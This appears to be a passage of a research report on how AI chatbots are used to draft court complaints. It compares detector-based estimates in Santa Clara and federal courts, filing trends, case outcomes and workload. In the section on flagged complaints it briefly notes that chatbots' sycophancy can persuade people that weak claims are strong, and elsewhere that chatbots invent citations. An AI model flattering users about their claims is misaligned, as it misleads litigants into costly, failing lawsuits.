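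Professional duties probably explain less of the gap than one might expect. Lawyers can lose their licenses over false filings, and *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify cited authorities. But these duties concern accuracy, so a lawyer could correct the citations in a chatbot's draft and file the rest unchanged, and a detector would still find signs of AI. The duty to protect clients' secrets may matter more, because it gives lawyers a reason not to paste a client's story into a public chatbot.

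*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in New York, the obligations that come with signing a court paper bind everyone in the case, including people without lawyers. Lawyers and people without lawyers differ more in their ability to meet these obligations than in the obligations themselves. According to the paper, there is no known research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI legal writing. The paper also notes that lawyers must understand the limits of their AI tools, but the evidence they would need to do so does not yet exist.

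The two groups also bring different kinds of cases. *The New Pro Se* reports that before ChatGPT, self-represented plaintiffs brought about 28% of federal civil rights cases but 11% of cases in another large category, "other statutory". State courts may have similar contrasts. As a hypothetical example, signs of AI might appear in 60% of employment complaints and 20% of injury complaints, whoever files them. If four-fifths of self-represented complaints concerned employment and four-fifths of lawyers' complaints concerned injuries, the groups' rates would be 52% and 28%, a 24-point gap even though both groups used AI equally for the same kind of case. Comparing the groups within each case type would show how much of Santa Clara's 39-point gap comes from the difference in the cases they bring.

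### AI use and editing

Part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly people edit AI text. A complaint pasted straight from a chatbot should resemble the hallucinated filings more than one a lawyer has reworked does. Georgetown Law cites research that found detectors were less accurate on text that mixed human and AI writing, as a lawyer's edited draft does.

This effect could be large enough to produce the whole gap. The next table uses invented numbers and ignores false positives.

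| Group | Complaints drafted with AI | Share of those that the method counts | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Lawyers who use AI as often but edit more | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| Lawyers who edit no more but use AI less | 37% | 90% | 33% |

Both versions of the lawyers' row produce the reported figure, although lawyers use AI as much as everyone else in one and less than half as often in the other. The 41% detection rate is low but possible, because Pangram 4 missed more than half of the texts that a model had paraphrased in one of Rajendhran and colleagues' collections.

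The reference filings could widen the gap further. They come from Charlotin's database, where most of the American cases involve self-represented litigants. A 2026 complaint by a self-represented litigant may therefore resemble them partly because a chatbot wrote much of it and partly because self-represented litigants share certain habits. They might, for instance, recount events in chronological order or accuse the defendant of more wrongs than a lawyer would.

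Habits of this kind cannot explain the rise over time, because people without lawyers presumably had them in 2024 too, when the method found signs of AI in only 19% of their complaints. The same applies to any tendency to flag non-native English. The increase to 72% in two years therefore indicates growing AI use among people without lawyers more reliably than the gap between the two groups indicates lower use among lawyers.

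Other errors probably lower the measured rate for self-represented litigants, so their true rate could be above 72%. These litigants are likely to use the court's printed forms more often than lawyers do, and the printed text can hide what a chatbot added. But they may also write more when a chatbot helps them, which gives a detector more text to judge. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Virginia, which observed in September 2025 that AI tools increase such litigants' ability to "draft voluminous pleadings".

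The researchers could use filings they already have to estimate the effect of editing, since both lawyers and people without lawyers submitted filings with hallucinated citations. If the lawyers' filings score much lower, calibrating each group separately would raise the estimate for lawyers and narrow the gap between the groups. The estimate for lawyers would probably still be too low, because lawyers who missed a fake citation probably edited less than most.

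### Surveys of legal professionals

Surveys suggest that AI is more common in lawyers' work than a one-third share of complaints would indicate. In a spring 2025 Bloomberg Law survey of more than 750 respondents, 51% said their firms had bought or invested in generative AI tools, and another 21% said they planned to buy AI tools within a year, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). The legal software company 8am found in its 2026 industry report that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, Hicks reports.

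Younger lawyers may use AI more than their seniors. The Law360 Pulse survey found that 96% of summer associates used it in 2026. But many law students said in a Thomson Reuters survey that they worry about relying on AI, and some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar it from most coursework. Saxena reports that over 60% of federal judges have also used AI at least once.

None of these numbers measures how often lawyers use AI to draft complaints. Bloomberg Law asked about purchases, and a firm can buy a tool that few of its lawyers use. A summer associate who asks a chatbot to summarize a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial) uses AI at work, but not to draft a complaint. Survey respondents may also work at larger firms than the typical Santa Clara plaintiff's lawyer, who could well practice alone.

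If most legal professionals use AI, as the surveys indicate, the one-third share of complaints in the Stanford study can't be the share of lawyers who use it. Many must use it for other tasks, or edit its text until the signs are hard to detect. The surveys don't show which is more common.

The surveys also leave out self-represented litigants, the group with the higher rate, because they questioned only judges and people who work in or study law. *The New Pro Se* did not survey litigants either and, like the Stanford study, inferred AI use from the text. A court could ask people filing complaints whether they used AI, what they used it for, and how much they changed, and promise not to show the judge their answers. Some would still answer falsely. But if, for example, 75% of self-represented litigants and 70% of lawyers reported drafting with AI, differences in editing would be the most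 likely reason for the gap in the Stanford figures.

### New plaintiffs and old ones with a new tool

Like the headline figure, the 72% doesn't show how much of each complaint came from a model. It also doesn't show which product was used. Many legal research products run on the same models as public chatbots, so a detector may be unable to distinguish a lawyer's specialized tool from a free ChatGPT account.

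It is even harder to tell whether these people would have sued without AI. FindLaw suggests that before chatbots, many might have given up on their claims, good or bad. Zhong had already approached about 80 lawyers and organizations, so he was determined, but he might still have given up if he had to write the complaints alone. Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect even with two decades of federal data.

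The two Santa Clara rates limit how much of the increase new plaintiffs could explain. If self-represented litigants had filed 500 complaints in 2024, the 19% rate would mean that 95 showed signs of AI and 405 did not. If AI had only brought in new plaintiffs and everyone else had carried on as before, there would still be 405 complaints without signs of AI in 2026. With the rate at 72% that year, those 405 would be the remaining 28%, so the total would be about 1,450, nearly three times as many as in 2024. Unless self-represented complaints grew by that much, AI must have replaced some writing that people used to do themselves.

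A smaller increase would involve both changes. If the total rose by half, to 750, 540 complaints would show signs of AI and 210 would not. The number with signs of AI would have grown by 445. Of these, 195 would match the fall in complaints without signs of AI, and 250 would match the growth in the total. Some of those 250 plaintiffs might have sued even without AI, for example because of layoffs or rising rents.

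## Filing records and detector samples from the federal courts

Federal courts record whether each side in a case has a lawyer, so researchers can count self-represented plaintiffs year by year without judging how anyone wrote a complaint. Two 2026 studies used these records to look for an effect of AI. Both also searched complaints for signs of AI use, and those results are the closest federal equivalent of the Stanford figures.

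### The rise in self-represented cases

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, assembled records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. To see how much activity each case produced, they also matched the case records to 46 million docket entries, the items in a court's running log of a case.

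They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and organized mass litigation, which can outnumber all other cases. In fiscal 2020, for example, one Florida district recorded 196,000 self-represented filings, more than eight times the normal number for the whole country.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
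| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The 2025 count was 79% above the earlier average. In 2023 the count rose but the share did not, because cases with lawyers increased too. These figures come from the courts' annual tables. A separate case-level database gives different shares, 14.1% for 2022 and 19.9% for 2025, but shows a similar increase.

Total filings in 2025 exceeded the earlier average by 31,170, and self-represented cases made up 18,280 of the increase, or 59%. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued only because a chatbot made it possible, and others may have used one when they would otherwise have hired a lawyer. If most had replaced lawyers with chatbots, the number of represented cases should have fallen, unless new ones took their place. Shah and Levy found no such fall. In a preliminary check of last names, people who had sued before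 appeared to be suing somewhat more often, but this effect was small compared with the arrival of new filers.

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami School of Law, covers about 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025 and counts only cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. The share of such cases rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterward, and reached 22.30% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Both studies use the Federal Judicial Center's case database, so their agreement shows that the count is sound, but they are not independent findings. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) presents the same research under another title and should not count as a third study.

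The share rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT came out and by about 3 points a year afterward, with no sudden jump at the release. Gradual adoption of a new tool would produce this pattern, but so would any other pressure that built up over the same years.

Part of the increase comes from a shift in cases toward districts and subjects in which going without a lawyer was already common. The odds that a case had a self-represented plaintiff rose by about 60% overall, but by 36% once *The New Pro Se* adjusted for district and type of case.

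### Why Shah and Levy suspect AI

The increase came from cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, which averaged 19,705 a year in fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If lawyers had simply become less affordable, both numbers should have risen. A chatbot that helps people write complaints would mainly affect plaintiffs, who decide whether to start a case.

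Shah and Levy also predicted which kinds of case should rise most. In their model, a person hires a lawyer if the price, p, is lower than the lawyer's value to that person, V. This value is the better result the person expects plus the effort the lawyer saves. The share of people who sue without a lawyer is then the share whose V is below p, written F(p). If AI makes it easier to write one's own papers, V falls by some amount a, and the share becomes F(p + a). The change is roughly

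change in share ≈ a × f(p)

where f(p) measures how many people had a V close to the price. Self-representation should therefore rise most in the kinds of case where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer.

To test this, they ranked 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT and split them into two groups with about the same number of cases. The 48 "simple" types include civil rights, where people had represented themselves in 51% of cases in the largest category, foreclosure (31%) and employment (18%). The 38 "complex" types include insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one, and the result held when they moved the dividing line.

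The simple cases also suit a chatbot better. About 63% of them are of a type that has a standard complaint form published by the federal courts, compared with none of the complex cases. Patent and securities suits require specialist knowledge before filing and often lengthy disputes over evidence afterward, and a chatbot's draft does little to help with those disputes.

*The New Pro Se* grouped the cases differently and also found large differences between them.

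| Type of federal case | Change in self-represented plaintiffs' share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Other statutory | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | +7.4 |
| Real property | +7.2 |
| Torts, including injuries | +5.2 |
| Contract | +3.3 |
| Labor | +0.6 |
| Intellectual property | +0.1 |
| Social Security | −2.3 |
| Immigration | −3.7 |

The contrast between simple and complex cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose self-represented filings grow by 80% in every type of case while lawyers' filings stay the same. A type that starts at 30% self-represented would rise about 14 points, to 44%, and one that starts at 5% would rise about 4 points, to 9%, even though AI had affected both equally.

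Shah and Levy's docket figures suggest that something like this happened. Dividing docket entries per court by docket entries per case gives the number of self-represented cases per court. Between the years before ChatGPT and the second quarter of 2025, that number grew by nearly the same proportion for simple cases (about 88%) and complex ones (about 80%).

The District of Vermont alone may account for a good part of the growth in complex cases. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of these were immigration suits, which Shah and Levy class as complex, of the kind covered in the Reddit guide that recommended Microsoft Copilot. Vermont is also the clearest case of AI bringing people into court, because the guide's instructions survive and the filings followed them. However, Vermont explains little of the national rise, since the self-represented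 share for 2024 would have been only half a percentage point lower without it.

Self-represented filings rose nationwide. In all but six states, they were higher in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A change in the national economy or in federal policy might explain such a widespread rise, but a new policy at one courthouse could not.

Shah and Levy accept this limit. Chatbots became available to everyone at the same time, so there is no comparison group of courts without them. Researchers can compare each court only with its own past.

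### The 1,600 complaints

Shah and Levy also tested complaints with the Pangram detector, which Pangram Labs let them use, because rising case numbers do not show that anyone used AI. They took 200 complaints from each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in all. For each one, they picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They kept the first document if its description included "complaint" or "petition" and it had at least 500 characters. They removed the header that the court's software adds, then ran the rest through the detector.

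A complaint counted as flagged if Pangram gave it any probability above zero of containing AI-generated text. Even with this low threshold, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022.

| Year | Complaints flagged, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 | 18.0% |

The sample has only 200 complaints a year, so the 2026 share could be anywhere from about 13% to 24% based on sampling error alone. But the rise since 2023 is far too large to be due to chance.

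Shah and Levy's sample includes complaints filed with and without lawyers ("either pro se or represented"), so the federal 18% should be compared with Stanford's "more than a third" for all non-debt complaints. Comparing it with Santa Clara's 72% for self-represented litigants would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two court systems. Shah and Levy also say that self-represented plaintiffs are under-represented in their sample. The complaints came from CourtListener's public archive, which depends on users of a browser extension who upload court documents as they read them. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers.

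Lawyers must have written a good number of the flagged complaints. If a tenth of the 2026 sample came from people without lawyers and Pangram flagged all of their complaints, it would still have had to flag about 9% of the lawyers' complaints to reach 18% overall. If AI use in the two groups instead differed by the same ratio as in Santa Clara, the rates would be about 35% for self-represented plaintiffs and 16% for lawyers. Shah and Levy do not report separate rates, and gaps in the archive make it hard for them to repeat the test on self-represented complaints alone.

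### Measuring style without a commercial detector

*The New Pro Se* examines 12,842 complaints, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs between fiscal 2018 and 2025. They come from civil rights and "other statutory" cases, the two categories with the largest increases. Together, these categories make up about 37% of federal civil filings.

Instead of Pangram, the study measures three features of the text that anyone can check:

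- how much sentence length varies, since AI text tends to be more even
- how often the text uses words that language models favor
- how varied the vocabulary is within short stretches of text, since AI text tends to repeat itself less

The study ranks each complaint from 0 to 1 on each of the three features, with 1 the most AI-like. It flags a complaint if the three ranks add up to more than 2.25. A complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would be flagged because they total 2.4, even though none of them is extreme.

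Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracts the share of older complaints that exceed the same threshold. This leaves a net rise of 9.8 percentage points across all complaints, 13.9 points among those that plaintiffs wrote from scratch, and 4.3 points among those on court forms. The rise may be smaller for forms because the printed text hides some of the AI writing, or because people who use forms have less need for a chatbot.

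The threshold matters, but much less than it did for the detector in Santa Clara. For complaints written from scratch, the net rise is 15.4 points at a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points at 2.50.

The study includes several checks on its method, some stronger than others. The flagged share has a correlation of 0.94 with the number of ChatGPT users, where 1 is perfect. This is weak support, because any two things that rose steadily from 2023 to 2025 would show a high correlation. The increase in how often the three features occur together is more convincing. If the features were unrelated, a small, predictable share of complaints would rank high on all three. The actual share was 1.33 times that prediction before ChatGPT and 2.60 times afterward. A gradual change in legal style could alter each feature separately, but it is less likely to make all three appear in the same documents.

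Most of the flagged complaints seem to have come from people new to federal court. Among complaints written from scratch after ChatGPT's release, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample for 79.4% of flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in a different court or type of case. But flagged complaints became more common toward the end of the period, when there were more earlier names to match. That would tend to make their plaintiffs look like repeat filers, so the true difference could be larger. The higher share of new names among flagged complaints is evidence against the idea that a few habitual litigants with chatbots filed most of the AI-drafted complaints.

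### Georgetown Law's objections

Georgetown Law's commentary on Shah and Levy argues that they rely on a suspect tool and overlook other reasons why people go to court alone. It objects that Pangram has not been tested on legal text, that it is a proprietary "black-box algorithm," and that Shah and Levy cite only one working paper in support of it. It also warns that errors in either direction could mislead policymakers if other researchers repeated the exercise in state courts.

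Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI text. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so the test provides little evidence of how Pangram treats a complaint by a self-represented plaintiff who learned English as an adult. AI text that Pangram misses is a more serious problem, but it would make the 18% estimate too low.

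The study's main finding comes from millions of case records, and its sample of 1,600 complaints includes some filed by lawyers. The commentary also wrongly describes those complaints as the data "at the center of the paper" and says that people without lawyers filed them. The objection to Pangram weakens the evidence that AI caused the rise in self-represented filings, but the rise itself, from about 23,000 a year to 41,490, does not depend on Pangram's results.

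Georgetown Law's other objection is that the causes may be economic or political. This is harder to dismiss because it concerns the filing counts themselves. Georgetown Law points out that filings began to recover in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on their bills get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Georgetown Law also argues that Shah and Levy's complex cases, such as patent and securities suits, involve richer people, so hardship alone might increase self-representation in simple cases.

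Economic hardship explains these records poorly. People sued over unpaid bills are defendants, usually in state court, and the number of federal cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. Hardship should also have increased the share of self-represented litigants who ask the court to waive the filing fee, but *The New Pro Se* found that this share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those rates apply to all the self-represented plaintiffs it counted, filings with a waiver request grew by about 31% and filings without one by 72%. Economic trouble may well have added some cases, for instance after layoffs, but people who could pay the fee account for most of the growth.

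Sources disagree about whether the share of self-represented filings rose during the previous recession. Georgetown Law interprets Shah and Levy's data as showing that these filings grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% to 14% of the total. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the rate stayed at about 11% through the same recession. If Georgetown Law is right, the share can rise four percentage points in four years without AI, and the recent rise of about five points in three years looks less unusual.

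For 2025, the commentary suggests a political cause. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders, had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost most of its lawyers. People these agencies might have helped may have sued for themselves instead, and civil rights is one of the categories that grew most.

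This could explain some of the increase in fiscal 2025, when self-represented cases grew by about 10,000, the largest rise of any year. The self-represented share rose by 2.3 points that year, but it had already risen by 3.1 points in fiscal 2024, which this cannot explain because that year ended before the November 2024 election. AI is the most plausible main cause of the overall rise, mainly because it accounts for all three of the timing, the growth among plaintiffs and the change in the complaints' text. How much of the rise it caused is unknown.

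### Comparing the federal and state figures

The federal studies and the Stanford study overlap in two places.

| Complaints compared | Federal courts | Santa Clara |
|---|---|---|
| By lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, 2026 | 18% | More than a third |
| By self-represented plaintiffs, around 2024 | Net rise of 9.8 points, or 13.9 without forms | 19% |

In the second row, *The New Pro Se* averages over complaints filed from the end of November 2022 to September 2025, a period centered on spring 2024. The closest Santa Clara figure is therefore the 19% that Focal News reports for 2024, not the 72% for 2026. On this comparison the state and federal results are fairly close, although the two studies measure AI use in very different ways. The larger gap to explain is in the first row, where the state figure is about twice the federal one.

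According to Shah and Levy, a federal complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible, while most state courts require less. They therefore expected AI to have a larger effect on self-representation in state courts. The higher Stanford figure does not confirm this, because it measures how people write complaints rather than how many people sue. It is also unclear how the stricter federal standard affects AI drafting, since it might deter some people who would use a chatbot but give those who do sue more reason to use one.

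There is no good reason yet to attribute the gap between the Stanford and federal figures to Silicon Valley being the home of the AI industry. The federal sample covers the whole country, and in *The New Pro Se*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, had the lowest share of flagged complaints of any circuit, at 14.9%. The Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah, had the highest, at 33.3%. Santa Clara could still differ from the rest of the Ninth Circuit, and the circuits' complaints may differ in subject.

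Shah and Levy note that the federal filing fee is about double what the typical state court charges. California's fee for larger claims is close to the federal one, so fees are unlikely to explain a difference between Santa Clara and the federal courts. They would matter more in a comparison with a state with lower fees.

The archive has too few complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, which lowers the federal figure, but probably not by much. If the rates were 35% for self-represented plaintiffs and 16% for lawyers, raising the self-represented share of the sample from 5% to 17% would add only about two percentage points.

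The Stanford figure excludes debt collection, but the federal sample doesn't exclude any comparable group of bulk filings. Federal courts see few debt collection suits but many Social Security appeals. Specialist lawyers file these appeals in volume, and there is probably little in them for a chatbot to write. If they made up a quarter of the federal sample and none showed signs of AI, the share of the remaining cases that did would be 24%, compared with 18% for the whole sample. A comparison should exclude routine bulk cases from both figures or from neither.

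Shah and Levy's last complaints date from early 2026, while the Stanford researchers published in November and may have included complaints from many more months. The federal share had risen 7.5 points since 2025, or about a point a month. If that rise continued, a federal sample from mid-2026 would have shown 21% to 23%.

Shah and Levy flag a complaint if Pangram finds any sign of AI text in it, while Stanford HAI describes its estimate as the share of complaints closer to the hallucinated filings than to older ones. A complaint with one AI-written paragraph might therefore count in the first study but not in the second. This difference should make the federal figure higher than Stanford's, so it cannot explain why the federal figure is lower.

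The Stanford team adjusted its estimate for AI-assisted complaints that a detector misses, and Shah and Levy did not. That difference could explain the whole gap between their estimates if Pangram missed roughly half of the AI-assisted complaints, which is possible given its trouble with the hallucinated filings. Shah and Levy could not have corrected for the missed complaints by lowering their threshold, because they already counted every score above zero.

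Pangram may have missed fewer than that, because the other differences also contribute to the gap. If the federal share had reached 22% by mid-2026, and a quarter of the cases were routine filings without AI, the share among the rest would be about 29%. Pangram would then have to miss only about one in six AI-assisted complaints for the federal and state figures to match. The size of the routine group is a guess, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise even if people used AI equally often in both systems. The higher state figure is therefore poor evidence that AI drafting is more common in state courts.

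The growth rates are easier to compare than the levels, because a detector that misses the same proportion of AI-assisted complaints every year understates their share but not its rate of growth. The federal share grew about fivefold between 2024 and early 2026, from 3.5% to 18%. In Santa Clara, the share for self-represented litigants grew almost fourfold between 2024 and 2026. The groups differ, and the federal figure for 2024 rests on only seven flagged complaints, but AI drafting clearly grew quickly in both systems.

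A fair test would apply the Stanford method to complaints from Santa Clara and from the federal Northern District of California, which covers the same area. It would use complaints from the same months, calibrate the detector on older complaints from each court, and report results separately for lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs. Employment discrimination would be a good subject to start with, because a worker in San Jose can often bring much the same claim in either court.

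## Outcomes and court workload

The Stanford study measured how people write complaints but did not track who won. Pfefferkorn cautioned that AI use "doesn't imply anything about quality" and said future research could examine the link between AI drafting and results, Focal News reports. She added that people will have to adjust their expectations of AI if it helps them draft but not win. The two federal studies did look at results, and their findings appear at first to disagree.

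### Results before and after ChatGPT

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many are still open. Shah and Levy give the example of a court where half of all cases last six months and half last 18. Cases filed long ago have an average length of 12 months. Among cases filed last year, only the quick half has finished, so the average is six months and the court seems twice as fast. To avoid this error, they counted only what happened in a case's first 180 days. They also left out cases filed less than 180 days before their data ended on 31 December 2025.

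By this measure, self-represented cases ended no faster or slower than in fiscal 2015 to 2019. The mix of results changed only a little.

| Result within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy found little sign that courts were dismissing a larger share of cases, although they had reason to expect it, since easier filing should attract weaker claims. Judges still had more dismissals to write, because about twice as many cases ended within the window. The number of dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500 by the second quarter of 2025.

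Georgetown Law draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same figures. It argues that people without lawyers are harder to describe as a burden on the courts if they lose less often and settle more.

Part of the fall in losses probably comes from a change in the mix of cases. The self-represented cases include those in which only the defendant lacks a lawyer, and by Shah and Levy's counts these fell from 18.5% of the group in fiscal 2015–2022 to 8.8% in 2025. Defendants without lawyers often lose by default. If they lost half of their cases and the rest of the group lost 12%, the change in the mix alone would lower the losing share from about 19% to 15%.

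The very small number of wins is also misleading. When an immigrant sues over a delayed application and the agency then decides it, he has what he sued for, but the case may end without a judgment for either side. Settlements are equally hard to interpret because the records do not show how much the plaintiff received.

### Flagged and unflagged complaints

*The New Pro Se* compares complaints that its writing-style test flagged as AI-like with those it did not flag, all from after ChatGPT's release. The comparison covers only closed cases in which plaintiffs wrote their civil rights or "other statutory" complaints from scratch. The test flagged 406 of these complaints and left 1,911 unflagged.

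| Result | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Dismissals here exclude settlements and cases the plaintiff withdrew. Chance probably doesn't explain the first two gaps, but it could easily explain the third. Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of them (6.4%). A fourth win would have raised the rate to 8.5%, slightly above the rate for unflagged complaints. The study therefore has too few judgments to show whether AI-assisted plaintiffs are more or less likely to win one.

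Counting only closed cases may have inflated the other two gaps. Flagged complaints became more common toward the end of the period, so they are newer on average, and a new case that has already closed must have closed quickly. Suppose that judges dismiss half of all cases after six months and the other half settle after 18, whether or not a chatbot wrote the complaint. Suppose also that 60% of flagged complaints and 30% of unflagged ones were filed six to 18 months before the data end, and the rest earlier. Among closed cases, the dismissal rate would then be 71% for flagged complaints and 59% for unflagged ones, even though both groups had the same chance of dismissal. *The New Pro Se* warns that many recent cases are still open, but unlike Shah and Levy, it does not apply a fixed window.

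Some of the gap may well be real. *The New Pro Se* suggests that chatbots supply citations and legal phrasing, while federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Flagged complaints had more citations, but citations cannot replace facts such as the date a manager refused a promotion. Easier drafting may also bring in weak claims that people would once have dropped. Chatbots' tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, could add to this by persuading some people that a poor claim is a good one. The study cannot separate these explanations.

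Clearer writing could also lead to earlier dismissals. A judge may need weeks and a second round of papers to discover that a confused handwritten complaint has no legal basis, but can see the same flaw at once in a well-organized one. An early dismissal would save the court work and spare the plaintiff months of effort on a claim that would fail anyway.

### Why both findings can hold

The flagged complaints make up 17.5% of the closed cases in *The New Pro Se*, too few to move the overall dismissal rate much. That rate is 54.9%, only 1.3 percentage points above the rate for unflagged complaints. A difference that small would barely show in Shah and Levy's comparison, which covers every type of non-prisoner case.

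A steady average can also hide two effects that cancel out. Suppose judges used to dismiss 60 of every 100 self-represented cases. With chatbots helping the same 100 plaintiffs, judges dismiss only 55 of their cases. But chatbots also lead 80 new plaintiffs with weaker claims to sue, and judges dismiss 56 of those cases. The overall dismissal rate is now 111 out of 180, or 62%, close to the original 60%.

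Comparing flagged with unflagged complaints has a similar weakness, because people who use a chatbot may have different claims from people who don't. For example, people might be especially likely to use one after several lawyers have turned them down. Neither study assigned AI to plaintiffs at random, so neither can show how the same claim would have fared without it.

### Evidence from experiments

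Randomized trials of legal help avoid this problem, but they predate chatbots. Both federal studies cite a 2013 trial by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy in a Massachusetts court. Shah and Levy cite it as evidence that legal assistance materially improves results, while *The New Pro Se* cites it among work showing that surface-level help does not reliably do so.

The two lessons are compatible. The trial examined the limits of "unbundled" assistance, in which a lawyer handles only part of a case, and the help a chatbot gives by drafting a complaint is closer to this than to full representation. Levy told MIT Technology Review that people without lawyers still mostly lose because a lawsuit is a complex task and "not all of it is just drafting text".

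Experiments with language models in other kinds of work are more encouraging. Shah and Levy review randomized and similar studies, published from 2023 to 2025, in which people using the models became more productive at writing, customer service, consulting and job search. The least skilled workers often gained the most. If that pattern applied to legal drafting, a tenant who had never seen a complaint would gain more than an experienced lawyer.

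These results apply better to how complaints are written than to how cases turn out. Plaintiffs, unlike customer service workers, face opponents who are paid to find faults in what they write. Plaintiffs also decide whether to sue, whereas workers in an experiment are usually assigned their tasks. A chatbot could improve every complaint it helps draft and still lower the average strength of the claims that reach court, if it leads more people with weak claims to sue.

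Tests of a model on its own resemble a real lawsuit even less. Shah and Levy cite research in which GPT-4, released in 2023, passed a simulated bar exam with a score of about 297, enough to qualify in every US jurisdiction. Current models are far more capable. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts, while a plaintiff has to work out which facts matter and remember to mention them.

A court's self-help center could run a more direct test by offering a drafting chatbot to a random half of the people who ask for help. Researchers would need to follow everyone in both groups, including those who decided not to sue, because good advice sometimes means telling a person that their claim will fail. A study limited to filed complaints would miss that benefit.

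### More activity in each case

Courts have more to process even though cases take no longer. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries in each case's first 180 days. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before ChatGPT and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, a rise of 38%. Total entries per court rose by 158%, because the number of cases also grew by 87% (1.38 × 1.87 is about 2.58).

The increase in entries per case came almost entirely from simple types of case, such as civil rights and employment. Their average rose from 16.4 to 24.3, while the average for complex types went from 19.0 to 19.2. One would expect this pattern if chatbots caused the increase.

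Entries per case began to rise clearly only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so other causes are possible. Shah and Levy attribute the delay to the time people took to adopt the technology. Georgetown Law points to changes in federal policy and cites a court staff attorney in Minnesota who saw filings by non-prisoners rise by half from around March 2025.

Cases in which every party had a lawyer also became busier, going from 18.2 entries to 22.5. The lawyers in these cases cannot have been reacting to a self-represented opponent who used a chatbot. Shah and Levy suggest that the lawyers may have been using AI themselves.

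Cases with lawyers had a smaller percentage increase, but there are so many of them that they added more docket entries in total. The table estimates total entries by multiplying entries per case by the yearly number of cases. The estimate is rough because the docket data cover 54 of the 94 federal districts and the 2025 figure for entries comes from a single quarter.

| | Self-represented cases | Cases with lawyers |
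|---|---|---|
| Entries per case before ChatGPT | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Entries per case in mid-2025 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Estimated yearly entries before ChatGPT | 0.39 million | 3.51 million |
| Estimated yearly entries in 2025 | 0.97 million | 4.62 million |

On this estimate, cases with lawyers produced about 1.1 million of the 1.7 million additional entries, or about two-thirds. That supports Georgetown Law's complaint that the debate over court workload focuses too much on people without lawyers.

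Docket entries are a crude measure of work, though, because an entry can be anything from a scheduling notice that a clerk enters in a minute to a 40-page motion. Self-represented cases probably take more of a judge's time per entry, because federal judges must read these litigants' filings generously and often have to explain procedures that a lawyer would know. The records also don't show how courts closed twice as many of these cases within 180 days. Judges and their staff may have worked longer hours or spent less time on each case.

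### What judges report

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has noticed more filings by people without lawyers and attributes the increase partly to AI. She recognizes its prose style and sometimes finds invented cases or quotations. But she told MIT Technology Review that she sees "better-drafted pleadings" and gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants write themselves.

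She says this is because she can usually follow the argument. Some self-represented litigants used to submit handwritten filings that took a judge a while to decipher. If she understands an argument better, she says, she can probably help the person a little more. She has also noticed that people in the courtroom who once mumbled when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently, having rehearsed with a chatbot.

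Braswell's account supports Ho's view that AI could improve complaints by people who have little other access to legal knowledge. An improved complaint can still be weaker than a lawyer's, or fail because the law does not cover the grievance.

Ho also says that a model may invent no cases and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon", as quoted in Focal News. Such arguments could take more work to deal with than fake citations, because someone has to read the cited cases to find the flaw. The opposing lawyer usually does this. If the opponent has no lawyer either, or never responds, the judge may be the only person who could notice the flaw.

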